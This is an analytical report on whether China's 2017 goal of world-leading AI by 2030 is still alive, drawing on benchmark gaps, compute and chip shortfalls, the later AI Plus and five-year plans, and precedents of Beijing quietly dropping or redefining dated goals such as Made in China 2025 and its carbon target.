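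The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. If so, rankings based on public questions understate the gap.

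News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller still:

- Stanford University's AI Index found the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026 and declared the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026).
- Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews.
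- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October and called it the lowest on record.

These figures can't all come from the same measure, since a 3% gap in October would not be a record low if the gap had been 2.7% in March. A percentage gap is also a poor guide to how many months behind a model is. DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, only 6% below the 154 scored by the best American model at the time. But OpenAI had passed 144.6 with models it released in April, seven and a half months earlier.

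Chinese writers discuss the gap openly. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a June essay on a Chinese technology site, compares models mainly by how much people use them and gives little weight to company launches and benchmarks. Its author thought Chinese models were level or slightly ahead in open models, small models, Chinese conversation and short video, but behind in long programming tasks, complicated use of software tools, and the reliability that large companies need. He expected China to take one to two years to catch up in complex programming, and two to four to win steady use by companies worldwide. If he is right, China could be level in both by 2030, though only just in the second.

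### Computing power, research and robots

China is furthest behind in computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts its current share of the world's AI computing at about 11%, measured by electrical power, and assumes it will rise to around 15% by 2031. An older count, published by Epoch AI in May 2025, gave China 15% of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and the United States about three-quarters. The two sources use different measures, so the lower figure doesn't show that China's share has fallen. Both place China a distant second, and the forecast has it still far behind in 2031, a year after the plan's deadline.

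The shortage is partly one of quality. Engineers at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Chinese companies still trained their frontier models largely on recent Nvidia chips in other countries. To compensate, Huawei links as many as 8,192 of its weaker chips into one system. Graylin considered this expensive but workable for training, though the system's running costs are less competitive. Making better chips at home requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Graylin's Chinese contacts thought usable domestic machines were about five years away, which would be around 2031.

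The United States also depends on a foreign supplier. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026). But American companies can buy those chips freely, and the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

Chinese researchers do much better in academic work. They produced 41% of the top AI papers, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of the AI Index. CIW's account of the same index puts China ahead in publications, total citations and patents. Later patents cite American patents more often than Chinese ones, and the United States produced 50 notable models to China's 30. American companies attracted $285.9 billion in private AI investment. China's lead is therefore strongest in quantity, though its share of top papers shows that the lead now extends to quality.

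Talent is difficult to compare. China Daily's *White paper details Shanghai's rise as AI manufacturing hub* (2026) reports that Shanghai has nearly 300,000 AI professionals, about a third of the national total, so China must have roughly 900,000. A headcount like this gives little idea of whether China leads, because it mixes the few hundred people who can design a frontier model with a great many who install or maintain AI products.

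China also has more companies near the frontier than the United States. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three leading companies at the frontier, while China has a changing group of dozens of strong labs. That makes China less dependent on any one company, but having many followers does not make it the leader. The number of strong Chinese labs may also be falling. Graylin reported that the Shanghai conference showed far fewer models in 2026 than a year earlier, when it showed more than 100.

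Robotics is probably the AI application in which China has the best claim to lead the world. China installs more robots than any other country, and Li Lecheng counted more than 300 humanoid products from Chinese companies by the end of 2025. Graylin thought Washington underestimated China's advantage in robot hardware and supply chains, but that the real constraint was software, including the training that lets a robot handle objects. He considered progress in software a better measure than sales. Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, built only 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids in 2025 and still did about 80% of its assembly work by hand.

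### Who would decide?

No one has the job of deciding whether China has met the 2030 goal. The plan names no assessor and sets no index or margin for "world-leading", so the answer depends largely on which measure is used. China could claim the lead today in open-weight models, publications and robots, but not in the best closed models or computing power.

Officials who wanted to declare success in 2030 could choose from plenty of evidence. CAICT already runs a benchmark suite called Fangsheng, which tests Chinese and foreign models side by side, so the government would not need a foreign index. But it might prefer to cite Stanford's judgment that the gap has "effectively closed", which would be more credible than a claim from CAICT because Stanford is independent of the Party.

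Official language on the subject is also broad. Li Meng placed China's AI in the world's "first tier" in July 2017, and CCID placed it there again in January 2026, although China's position had improved a great deal in between.

The disputed wording makes it even easier to judge the goal met. China is arguably already *a* main world centre of AI innovation. Whether it is "overall world-leading" is more debatable, but officials could defend the claim by saying that China shares that rank. On the evidence of late 2026, China would clearly fall short only if the goal meant becoming *the* primary centre.

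This weakens the goal as a commitment. China has passed its target for the core industry, so officials who want to push ahead regardless of the consequences can't point to a shortfall there. Officials who want to slow down in some area could say that China has already done what it promised, and there is no formal test to prove them wrong.

An official verdict would not convince everyone, though. Independent testers publish new scores whenever a major model appears, and Beijing can't edit those the way it can its own assessments. If American models could do valuable work in 2030 that Chinese ones could not, engineers and business customers would notice, whatever the People's Daily wrote. The Huxiu essay suggests a similar test, whether large numbers of users give up Western products for Chinese ones. Even CCID, which puts China in the first tier, complained about restricted access to advanced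 chips, models that disappoint on complex tasks, and a shortage of good Chinese-language data.

A lasting gap might not by itself lead people to call the goal a failure. By Epoch's measure, American companies have had the most capable models without a break since 2023, yet most of the coverage in 2026 was about China catching up. People seem to judge China more by its progress than by its position, so a steady lag of three or four months could pass for success.

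A widening gap would make success harder to claim. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November of a lag of up to nine months, citing chip controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. That would exceed China's average lag for 2023 to 2025. If it happened shortly before 2030, officials could still declare the goal met, but few people outside the government would agree.

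## How have Chinese leaders restated or softened the goal since 2017?

No Chinese leader has withdrawn the 2030 goal, but the main official texts since 2017 do not repeat it. Xi Jinping and the State Council still want China to be ahead in AI but no longer say by when. The AI target they now set for 2030 is for its use. AI Plus, the State Council's August 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy and government, sets a target of more than 90% uptake of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) by that year.

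| Date | Text | Main audience | World-leading AI? | 2030 target for AI? | Main wording on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | The 2017 plan, State Council | Officials, companies | Yes | Yes | World-leading overall; a main world centre of AI innovation |
| October 2018 | Xi at a Politburo study session | Party officials | No | No | Theory in the front ranks; core technologies on the commanding heights |
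| March 2021 | 14th five-year plan | Officials, companies | No | No | One of several frontier technologies |
| October 2022 | Xi's report to the Party Congress | The Party | No | No | One of several new engines of growth |
| April 2025 | Xi at a Politburo study session | Party officials | No | No | Get in first, win advantages, face up to the gaps |
| August 2025 | AI Plus, State Council | Officials, companies | No | Yes, for use | Over 90% uptake; the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth |
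| October 2025 | Central Committee's recommendations | The Party, planners | No | No | Seize the commanding heights of AI application |
| March 2026 | 15th five-year plan | Officials, companies | No | No | The same phrase, plus exploring paths to general AI |
| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | Foreign governments, companies | No | No | A "symphony" of cooperation |

The two Politburo entries are based on Xinhua summaries. Xi may have been blunter in the meetings, but lower officials act on the published version.

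### Fading from view, 2018 to 2022

The Politburo, the group of about 24 leaders from which the Standing Committee is drawn, holds occasional study sessions where an expert lectures and then Xi speaks. The sessions are partly publicity. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), a translation of Xinhua's summary, cites the scholar Yiyi Lu on their uses, which include building consensus among the leaders and sending signals to lower officials.

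On 31 October 2018, the subject was AI and the lecturer was Gao Wen of Peking University. He had sat on the advisory committee for the 2017 plan, so anyone present is very unlikely to have forgotten it. Xi called AI a strategic handhold for gaining the initiative in global science and technology competition. He wanted Chinese research on AI theory to be in the front ranks and China to occupy the high ground in core technologies. The first demand is a little weaker than leading the world, because several countries can share the front ranks. The second is about as strong as anything in the 2017 plan. Xi left out the date, but he had little need to repeat it, since the plan was only 15 months old and the education ministry had copied its three dates that April.

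The next two texts gave AI a smaller place. The 14th five-year plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和2035年远景目标纲要*) listed AI among frontier fields such as quantum information, chips and brain science. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, counts six mentions of AI in the plan and, in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), calls AI a "sideshow" at that stage. In his report to the Party Congress in October 2022, Xi named AI once, as one of several new engines of growth alongside biotechnology, new energy and new materials.

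Xi's report is weak evidence that China's leaders had softened the goal. ChatGPT appeared six weeks later, and until then most governments saw AI as one promising technology among many. The leaders had no obvious reason to back away from the 2030 goal, and they were giving AI less attention than they did later. Their silence after 2022 is more interesting, because AI then became a central subject of Chinese policy and they still did not bring the goal back.

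### The April 2025 session

On 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek had surprised the industry, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. This would have been a natural occasion to restate the goal. Xi said that China's overall strength in AI had made a systematic leap, but that weaknesses remained in basic theory and core technologies. He told officials to face up to the gaps and redouble their efforts, concentrating on high-end chips and basic software. He also wanted AI development to be "strongly oriented towards applications", a phrase that Xinhua put in its headline.

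Xi came closest to setting a rank for China midway through his April 2025 remarks to a Politburo study session. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, a translation from a Washington think tank, has him explaining what China must do to "take the lead and gain an advantage" in AI. The introduction to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) goes further and says that Xi stressed achieving "superiority". The Chinese, *zhanling xianji, yingde youshi*, is closer to "get in first and win advantages". Xi was certainly talking about competition, but he did not say how far ahead China should be, or when. He said that getting there required breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, so he still thought that advantage in AI depended on invention as well as use.

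English readers can also mistake who is supposed to lead whom. On a visit to Shanghai the same month, Xi urged the city to take the lead in every aspect of AI development and governance, according to Fudan University's *Advancing AI as a "Nascent Industry"* (2026). He meant that Shanghai should set an example for other parts of China.

### AI Plus

China's State Council issued AI Plus as document No. 11 of 2025, dated 21 August. It has the same author and the same formal standing as the 2017 plan, and it also has three steps:

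- By 2027, China is to achieve broad and deep integration of AI in six areas, with uptake of new smart devices and agents above 70% and fast growth in the core industries of the intelligent economy.
- By 2030, AI is to support "high-quality development" in every respect, with uptake above 90% and the intelligent economy an important source of growth.
- By 2035, China is to have fully entered a new stage of the intelligent economy and intelligent society.

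The six areas are science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government, and global cooperation.

The third step of the 2017 plan paired world-leading technology with an intelligent economy and an intelligent society. In AI Plus, the State Council in effect kept the economic half of that step, with a new measure and a later deadline of 2035, and left out the half about China's rank. It also dropped the yuan targets for AI and related industries and put the planning commission in charge of coordination. AI Plus does not cite the 2017 plan, either as its basis or as something it replaces.

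Uptake is a very different target from world leadership, because China can reach 90% whatever American companies do. It could do so with models six months behind the best, or even with foreign models if the government allowed them. The State Council did not define uptake, so it might mean the share of people, companies or devices sold. The smart devices it lists include AI phones and computers, connected cars, household gadgets and wearables. Most new phones will probably have some AI in them by 2030 anyway, so the target would be easy to meet if officials counted phones.

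In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, endorses the view that the numbers are aspirations meant to guide where Party officials and companies direct their efforts, rather than real targets. She thinks productivity per worker in each industry would measure success better than the number of robots installed. The same could be said of AI agents, since a company can give every employee one and get no more work done.

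Two phrases in the rest of AI Plus come near to a ranking, though both are much weaker than "world-leading overall". For 2027, the State Council says China will be *shuaixian* in integrating AI with the six areas. CSET's translation has "take the lead in achieving". The word can mean being ahead of other countries, but Chinese officials also use it for doing something first or early. Here it could mean that the six areas will move ahead of the rest of the economy. The State Council also wants open-source projects and tools with "international influence".

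AI Plus also supports research. The State Council wants AI to speed up major discoveries "from 0 to 1", and it backs new model architectures, more efficient training, domestic chips and very large computing clusters. It tells researchers to explore AI's "no man's land", an expression Xi used in 2018. But most of this comes in the second half, under basic support, after the six areas of use. A Chinese lab seeking money for a frontier model could cite AI Plus, but it would have a stronger case if it explained how hospitals or factories would use the model.

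State media then presented the new dates as China's timetable for AI as a whole. *China's AI blueprint* (2025), an editorial in the official English-language weekly Beijing Review, described a "three-step timeline" of 70% by 2027, 90% by 2030 and a mature intelligent economy and society by 2035. Officials had also described the 2017 plan in three steps, and its 2030 step was still ahead, but someone who read only the editorial would think the 2030 target was 90%.

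### The commanding heights

The Party's Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th five-year plan on 23 October 2025 (CCP Central Committee 2025, full text in Chinese). In the main line on AI, quoted by Huanqiu, the website of the state-run *Global Times*, the Committee calls on the country to seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial application and empower every trade. The plan itself repeats that line word for word.

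Chinese official writing has long used the phrase "commanding heights" (*zhigaodian*), and the leadership has applied it to AI since at least 2017, though its object has changed. The 2017 plan referred to the commanding heights of AI technology, and in October 2018 Xi spoke of those of core technologies. Since October 2025 the phrase has referred to industrial application. It still suggests a contest with other countries, and holding the commanding heights presumably still means being ahead of everyone else. But the contest is now about who uses AI best, at least in the sentence that officials quote.

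Chinese business leaders have a version of the same idea. In the Huanqiu article, Yang Yuanqing, chair of the computer maker Lenovo, says that AI has finished its "first half", in which companies mostly trained large models in the cloud, and entered a second half of large-scale use. This view suits Lenovo, which sells AI computers, and China, which is short of chips for training but has many factories.

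### The 15th five-year plan

Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the 15th five-year plan, up from six in the 14th. Paul Triolo, writing in the same DigiChina forum, thinks AI was once one priority among many and is now the organising principle of a wide industrial transformation. The leadership had plenty of room in the plan to renew the promise of world leadership if it had wanted to.

The Chinese text, which China's State Council drafted and the legislature approved in March 2026, gives AI most of three chapters:

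- The first is about supply. It covers computing power, models and data, and calls for faster breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies. It includes the plan's one reference to general AI, an instruction to "explore" paths for developing it.
- The second is about use, and opens with AI Plus and the commanding heights of application. It goes on to factories, schools, hospitals and government offices.
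- The third is about rules. It provides for safety assessments, the registration of algorithms, management of risk over an AI system's whole life, and an international framework in which many countries take part.

None of the three sets a world rank for Chinese AI. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an English version from a project on Chinese legal reform, lists the plan's 20 main indicators, and none of those sets one either. The nearest is an expected target for core digital industries to rise from 10.5% to 12.5% of GDP by 2030, and AI is only part of what it measures. A box on frontier science lists AI first, ahead of quantum technology and nuclear fusion, but it sets research tasks, such as developing better chips and new model designs and working on making models interpretable.

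The claim that the plan reaffirmed China's ambition to lead the world in AI has some basis. One of the main objectives, in EUCLERA's translation, is "securing a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields". The Chinese says that the fields in which China runs level or in front will clearly increase. This objective covers science and technology in general and does not mention AI. It is also rather modest, since it implies that China will still be behind in some fields in 2030. Elsewhere, EUCLERA translates "the commanding heights of technology" as a "dominant position", which sounds more aggressive than the original. A journalist working from the English could reasonably report that China was reaffirming a bid for dominance, but the 2030 goal is hard to find in the Chinese.

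It is more telling that the plan restates other dated goals but omits the AI goal, which falls due in the plan's last year. The plan promises that China's carbon emissions will peak on schedule, which means before 2030, and that the armed forces will reach their centenary goal on schedule, which means by 2027. It also repeats the aim of raising income per person to the level of a moderately developed country by 2035. Chinese planners evidently restate old deadlines when they want officials to keep to them.

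The reference to general AI, by contrast, suggests greater ambition, because the topic has moved from a box of research topics in the 2017 plan to the main text of a five-year plan. Johanna Costigan, one of the DigiChina forum's editors, thinks the government is acknowledging general AI as a worthwhile pursuit without staking the country's future on it. She notes that the premier's annual work report, issued at the same time, left it out, which suggests to her that officials see it as a longer-term aim. She also warns that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AI for general purposes as well as AI with human-like intelligence. Even so, Beijing's interest in the most capable systems has grown since 2017 while it has stopped repeating its promise to lead the world, so one evidently does not depend on the other.

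In the work report, the government did claim leadership in one field. It told the legislature that Chinese models had "spearheaded the development of the global open-source AI ecosystem", in the English version Chorzempa quotes. The claim was about something China had already done, in the part of AI where its lead is easiest to defend.

### What local officials copy

Local plans are a good test of which targets matter in practice, since the people who write them have to guess what Beijing will ask about later. Chongqing, a municipality of more than 30 million people that answers directly to the central government, published its plan for 2026 to 2030 on 31 July 2026. The plan sets the same target as AI Plus for uptake of new AI devices and agents, above 90% by 2030. It also calls for the core industries of the city's intelligent economy to exceed 250 billion yuan.

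Local officials added the second target. AI Plus sets no national target in yuan, but a city government can count revenue more easily than uptake, and it probably expects to be compared with other cities. The category's name has also changed, from the "core AI industry" in 2017 to the "core industries of the intelligent economy", and local officials have adopted the new name.

Chongqing's officials cite "relevant national plans", the city's own five-year plan and Xi's remarks on AI in the opening paragraphs, where such documents list their authority. They do not name the 2017 plan. They promise major breakthroughs in core technologies but give no numbers, and they want the city to be in the front rank within China by 2035. Eight years after local governments rushed to echo the 2017 plan, a local official can write a complete plan for AI up to 2030 around use, revenue and rank among Chinese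 cities. Chongqing is only one municipality, so its plan can't establish what the others are doing, but its planners had no obvious reason to be unusual.

### At home and abroad

Xi gave his most public speech on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, to an audience that included the UN secretary-general. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and called for international cooperation. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not mention 2030 or say where China should rank.

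Xi's solo performer was presumably the United States. He also objected to countries that overstretch national security in AI, which sounds like a complaint about American chip controls. A leader who wants other governments to resist one country's dominance would be unwise to announce in the same speech that his own country intends to dominate, so the omission reveals little about what Xi wants.

Xi's message varied by audience in 2018 too. In a letter to the first World AI Conference that September, he called AI a development opportunity that raised new problems in law, security, employment and ethics, and said countries needed to deepen cooperation and explore these problems together. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes the letter in a history of the event. Six weeks later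 Xi spoke to the Politburo about gaining the initiative in global competition. Chinese leaders have talked about cooperation to foreigners and about advantage to officials for as long as they have had an AI policy, so the gentle tone of July 2026 is weak evidence that their aims have changed.

The domestic texts are also closer to the speech than one might expect. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI could be an international public good, and AI Plus has a section on helping poorer countries and supporting the UN's role. On the day of the speech, the planning commission and other agencies published a plan for cooperation in areas including data, computing power and open-source AI, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Beijing clearly hopes that sharing AI will win it influence, which is also a form of competition. Thome reads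 the whole conference as a bid for global leadership in AI, and cites the 2017 goal as background. Her evidence, though, is mostly about diplomacy, in which a country can lead without having the best models. She points to a new international organisation based in Shanghai, the training places, and the growing audience for the event.

One line in the speech bears directly on the 2017 plan. Xi said that the core industries of China's intelligent economy were now worth more than 1 trillion yuan. That sum was the plan's 2030 target for the core AI industry, but Xi did not point this out, and state media had not done so in March either. (The two categories may not match exactly.)

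American leaders have stated their ambition more openly. Chorzempa quotes the Trump administration's AI plan as seeking "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He stresses the similarities between the two governments, since China's 15th Five-Year Plan also aims to win the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". But a country can hold the initiative while it is still behind.

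### Has anyone repeated the 2017 sentence?

Between 2024 and 2026, no minister or top leader appears to have repeated in public the full sentence setting the 2030 goal. A vice-minister may well have quoted it at a provincial forum, but senior officials have not regularly used it when speaking about AI.

Parts of the 2017 goal have survived, such as the "major AI innovation center" in Xinhua's 2024 report and the figure of 10 trillion yuan for related industries, which the head of the planning commission mentioned in March 2026. A Huanqiu article on Xi and AI mentions the 2017 plan as a milestone, then immediately turns to the higher priority AI received in the 14th five-year plan.

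Ministries still describe their goals in terms of world rank when the deadline is sooner than 2030. In January 2026, the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies published *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), with targets for 2027. They want China's AI industry to stay in the world's front ranks, both in size and in how much it supports other industries, and they want a globally leading open-source ecosystem. Officials seem happy to use such language where China is already strong and the date is close enough to be safe.

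The state think tank CCID did something similar in January 2026, when it predicted that China would "continue" to lead the world in applying AI to industry. By CCID's account, China already leads in AI if leadership means application.

### Taken for granted, redefined or retired?

The 15th plan runs to 2030 and includes deadlines on carbon and the armed forces, but it doesn't mention leading the world in AI by 2030. If that were still an active commitment, the plan would probably have included it. One could argue that the goal stands without being repeated, since the State Council has not repealed the 2017 plan and Xi continues to talk about getting in first and winning advantages. The State Council's website also still carried the 2017 plan's full text in November 2025, but governments leave old documents online for years.

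There is no sign that the leadership has decided to retire the goal, although a quiet decision to do so would explain the silence well. Officials have a new three-step timetable and new targets for 2030, and Xi left the old targets out of a speech in which they would have flattered him. But the State Council could have written into AI Plus that the new policy replaced the 2017 plan, and it did not. Xi and the ministries also still want China to be ahead, and if anything they have become more ambitious about chips, basic theory and perhaps general AI.

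The idea that leadership now means adoption fits more of the evidence. It explains why officials now place the "commanding heights" in application rather than technology, why the 2030 target is 90% adoption, why Chongqing copied that target, and why CCID could say that China was already in front. Arcesati, an outside observer, takes much the same view, writing that the countries that successfully implement AI will determine who leads the AI revolution. Adoption also draws on the strengths that the State Council lists at the start of AI Plus: plentiful data, a complete range of industries and many settings for using AI.

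The evidence that leaders have redefined the goal is also limited. No leader has said that "world-leading" means adoption, and the State Council never compared China's 90% figure with any other country's. The same leaders keep asking for breakthroughs in chips and theory, which they would hardly need if only adoption mattered. More accurately, they have split the original goal in two. The 2030 date and the numbers now apply to adoption. Leaders still want China to be ahead in the technology itself, and say so in language at least as competitive as before, but they no longer set a deadline for it.

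The leadership could still restore the 2030 deadline. The next Party Congress is due in the autumn of 2027, the same year as AI Plus's first targets, and Xi or a successor will have to address what China has achieved in AI and what comes next. Repeating the aim of leading the world by 2030 would show that the Party had never dropped it. If the speech cites 70% uptake instead, it will be hard to argue that the Party still considers itself bound by the State Council's 2017 plan.

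## What has Beijing done with other dated goals that became costly?

Chinese leaders rarely announce that they are abandoning a goal. Since 2018 they have stopped mentioning an industrial plan, left out a growth target, changed how they measure a climate target, and ended a pandemic policy within weeks of promising to keep it. The pandemic policy is the only one of these cases in which they stopped the activity as well as talking about it. A limit on frontier AI would require them to stop an activity, so these cases are a much stronger precedent for quietly dropping the 2030 goal than for accepting a limit.

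### Made in China 2025

Made in China 2025 is the closest match to the 2017 plan. Premier Li Keqiang announced it in 2015 (PBS, *Made in China 2025*, 2019). It set targets for world market share, local sourcing and technical progress in ten key technologies (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Made in China 2025*, 2025). State media promoted it heavily. Chen counted more than 1,400 articles in Xinhua and the People's Daily from 2015 to 2017, more than one a day (*“Made in China 2025” Unmade?*, a study for the think tank MacroPolo).

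The plan became a problem for Beijing because of the United States. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published the report that launched the trade war, which mentioned the plan 116 times. The Trump administration announced tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods in April, and talks in early May ended without a deal. On 17 May both outlets almost completely stopped mentioning the plan, and together they ran only about 40 articles that mentioned it over the next year. A directive that leaked in June repeated an earlier order from the Party's propaganda department not to report on the plan.

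Senior officials also said less about the plan. *Beijing vows to upgrade country's manufacturing in 'two sessions' conference* (Meng, 2019) reports that Li left it out of his March 2019 work report for the first time in three years, while the government's science and technology budget rose by 13.4%. The planning commission dropped the plan from its report that month. The previous year's reports had both featured it prominently. But the Macau Daily Times judged that the ambition to upgrade industry had not weakened. Officials also largely stopped using phrases such as "self-sufficiency rate", which foreign critics had seized on, according to MERICS's *Evolving Made in China 2025*.

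The government did not explain any of this. The sharpest documented reaction at home came from Lou Jiwei, a former finance minister, who called the plan "a waste of money" during the 2019 session of the legislature. Asia Society's *The Story So Far* describes this as a rare public rebuke. But Lou was criticizing the plan, not the retreat from it, so his remark doesn't show that leaders faced consequences for going quiet.

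American negotiators got little from the silence, because they had asked Beijing to end subsidies for the industries in the plan. Chen calls the move a "concession in perception", though he can't prove what prompted it. In the same week Trump offered relief to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company under American sanctions, so the order may have been part of a bargain, or the timing may have been a coincidence. Beijing could also take the concession back. When another round of talks broke down in May 2019, the phrase began to reappear in state media, sometimes in ordinary domestic news.

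China kept working toward the plan's aims. The commission judged that by 2025 China had met or exceeded many of the targets and made significant gains in most of the fields where it fell short. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China found Chinese companies dominant in advanced shipbuilding, rail equipment and electric vehicles, according to the University of Jena's *Made in China 2025*. NBC Connecticut reported that the chamber also found China had missed several key targets. A year later, the US Chamber of Commerce wrote in its preface to Rhodium Group's *The Next Generation of Chinese Industrial Policy* (2026) that Beijing was "doubling down" on industrial policy. Foreign business lobbies have reasons to play up Chinese competition, but they would be unlikely to describe a policy that had ended in 2018 this way.

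### The growth target for 2020

The annual GDP growth target matters far more to Chinese officials than any plan for a single technology. From the early 1990s, it drove economic planning and local leaders' goals, according to The China Project's *China abandons GDP growth target* (2020). The 2012 Party Congress added a longer-term aim of doubling both GDP and household incomes between 2010 and 2020. Doubling GDP required growth of about 5.6% in 2020.

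The pandemic made that impossible. The economy shrank by 6.8% in the first quarter of 2020, and on 22 May Li Keqiang told the legislature that there would be no growth target for the year. It was the first time since 2002 that the government had not set one, according to Caixin Global's *China Ditches GDP Growth Target for 2020* (2020). Li cited uncertainty about the pandemic and world trade. He added that having no target would let the country concentrate on jobs, living standards and poverty, as CGTN's *Premier Li* (2020) reported.

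He did set other targets, but made them easier to meet. Feng and Bermingham (2020), writing in the South China Morning Post, reported targets of 9 million new urban jobs, down from 11 million the year before, and urban unemployment of around 6%, up from 5.5%.

China's economy grew by a little over 2% in 2020, so GDP ended the decade a few per cent short of double, although household incomes did double according to official figures. In July 2021 Xi nevertheless declared that China had built a "moderately prosperous society in all respects", the broader goal that included the doubling. The leadership had missed a number set by a Party Congress, which far outranks the State Council, and still claimed success on the general wording, which is all the 2030 AI goal has.

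Most of the documented reaction came from economists, some of whom approved. BOFIT (2020), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, welcomed the change because growth targets had encouraged debt and kept unprofitable companies alive. It also noted that the change might be temporary, and the government did set a growth target of above 6% for 2021.

Li's explanation was easy to accept because everyone could see the cause and most other economies were shrinking too. A leader who wanted to drop an AI deadline in the same way would need a similarly obvious reason. A serious AI accident might provide one, but a widening American lead would not, because citing it would mean admitting that China had lost ground.

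### The carbon target for 2025

The 14th five-year plan set a binding target, adopted by the legislature, to cut China's carbon intensity (the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of GDP) by 18% between 2020 and 2025. Xi had also personally pledged a 65% cut from 2005 levels by 2030, according to *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* by CREA, a research centre on energy and air pollution.

Meeting the target would have meant holding back some of the industries that kept the economy growing during and after the pandemic. Myllyvirta (2026) found in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* that the chemicals industry alone accounted for more than half of the growth in China's fossil fuel use over the five years. The reductions the government reported each year added up to only 12.4%. In September 2025 Huang Runqiu, the environment minister, admitted that the targets had become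 "more challenging" and blamed the pandemic and trade tensions.

In early 2026 officials reported a cut of 17.7% for the same five years, but they had changed what they were measuring. A footnote in the annual statistics now refers to emissions from "energy activities and industrial production". The new measure includes emissions from processes such as cement-making, which had shrunk with the property market, and appears to exclude fossil fuels that companies use as raw material for chemicals, which had grown quickly.

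Myllyvirta calculated that these changes explain about half of the difference between the old and new figures. He couldn't account for the other half, some 380 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and suspects gaps in how officials monitor the chemicals industry.

Three energy specialists defend the new measure in Dialogue Earth's *China’s new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*. They point out that it brings cement, steel and other heavy industry under a binding target for the first time. They also argue that a domestic indicator can't weaken China's international pledge, because other countries will judge that pledge by a separate national inventory of emissions. But they concede that the timing made the result look better, and they put the cut on the old measure at 13 to 15%. Critics and defenders therefore agree that China clearly missed its original target.

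The new figure is still 0.3 points below the target. This counts slightly in the officials' favour, because if they had cared only about meeting the target, they might have raised the figure by another 0.3 points. But they might also have stopped short because a near miss is more believable than an exact hit.

The 15th five-year plan says little about the shortfall and states that China accomplished the previous plan's "principal objectives and tasks" "with success", in EUCLERA's translation. It sets a target of a 17% cut by 2030 on the new measure. On the old one, China would have needed a cut of about 23% to keep Xi's pledge, according to LSE, the London university. *Chinas new carbon metrics erased half of emissions growth*, in The Standard, reported that the planning commission and the environment ministry did not immediately answer questions about the change.

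Most of the documented reaction came from climate specialists. Ryna Cui of the University of Maryland told Myllyvirta's publisher, Carbon Brief, that China's goals were improving in coverage, but that inconsistent definitions left "room for manipulation". The AI goal of being "world-leading overall" is easier to reinterpret than the 18% target, because officials could redefine it without changing its wording, whereas they had to change the calculation to meet the 18% target.

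### The end of zero-COVID

Zero-COVID had no end date, so it was not strictly a dated goal. But Xi was more closely tied to it than to the other three, and his government did abandon it. The policy used lockdowns, mass testing and forced quarantine to stamp out every outbreak. In October 2022 Xi told the Party Congress that it had achieved major positive results. The next month, Xinhua was still reporting his call for unwavering commitment to it.

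The policy had become very expensive by then. The China Data Lab at the University of California, San Diego, ran 16 surveys between 2019 and January 2024, each of about 1,000 urban Chinese. *China from the Ground Up*, by Liu, Guang and colleagues, reports that in September 2022 the share of respondents with a job fell sharply, and the share whose income didn't cover their expenses reached a record. In late November, a fire in Urumqi reportedly killed at least ten people during a lockdown. Protests broke out in many cities, and some protesters called on Xi to step down. In early December, the government lifted nearly all its restrictions.

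*China*, by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, says that protests forced the government to back down on zero-COVID. The protests probably hastened the decision, but the government had issued 20 guidelines easing the rules before the Urumqi fire that set off the protests. Omicron was also spreading too easily for lockdowns to contain it without intolerable harm.

Officials did not admit to a mistake. Commentaries in state media presented the reopening as a continuation of Xi's wise approach, according to Sinocism's *China’s Political Discourse December 2022*. Xinhua cited medical experts who compared Omicron to seasonal flu, a month after citing experts on how deadly it was. The official death count was hard to believe. TIME's *China’s Stunning U-Turn on Zero-COVID Goes From Suffocating Control to Callous Inaction* reported five official deaths on one December day and none the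 next, while dozens of hearses queued at a Beijing crematorium.

Trust in the central government fell before the reversal rather than because of it. *The Rally Effect of the COVID-19 Pandemic and the White Paper Movement* (2026), a study based on an eight-wave national survey, found that trust rose after the Wuhan lockdown of 2020 and had returned to its pre-pandemic level by the time of the protests. The San Diego surveys recorded their lowest trust at the height of the restrictions in 2022. In later waves, trust fell no further but remained below its earlier level.

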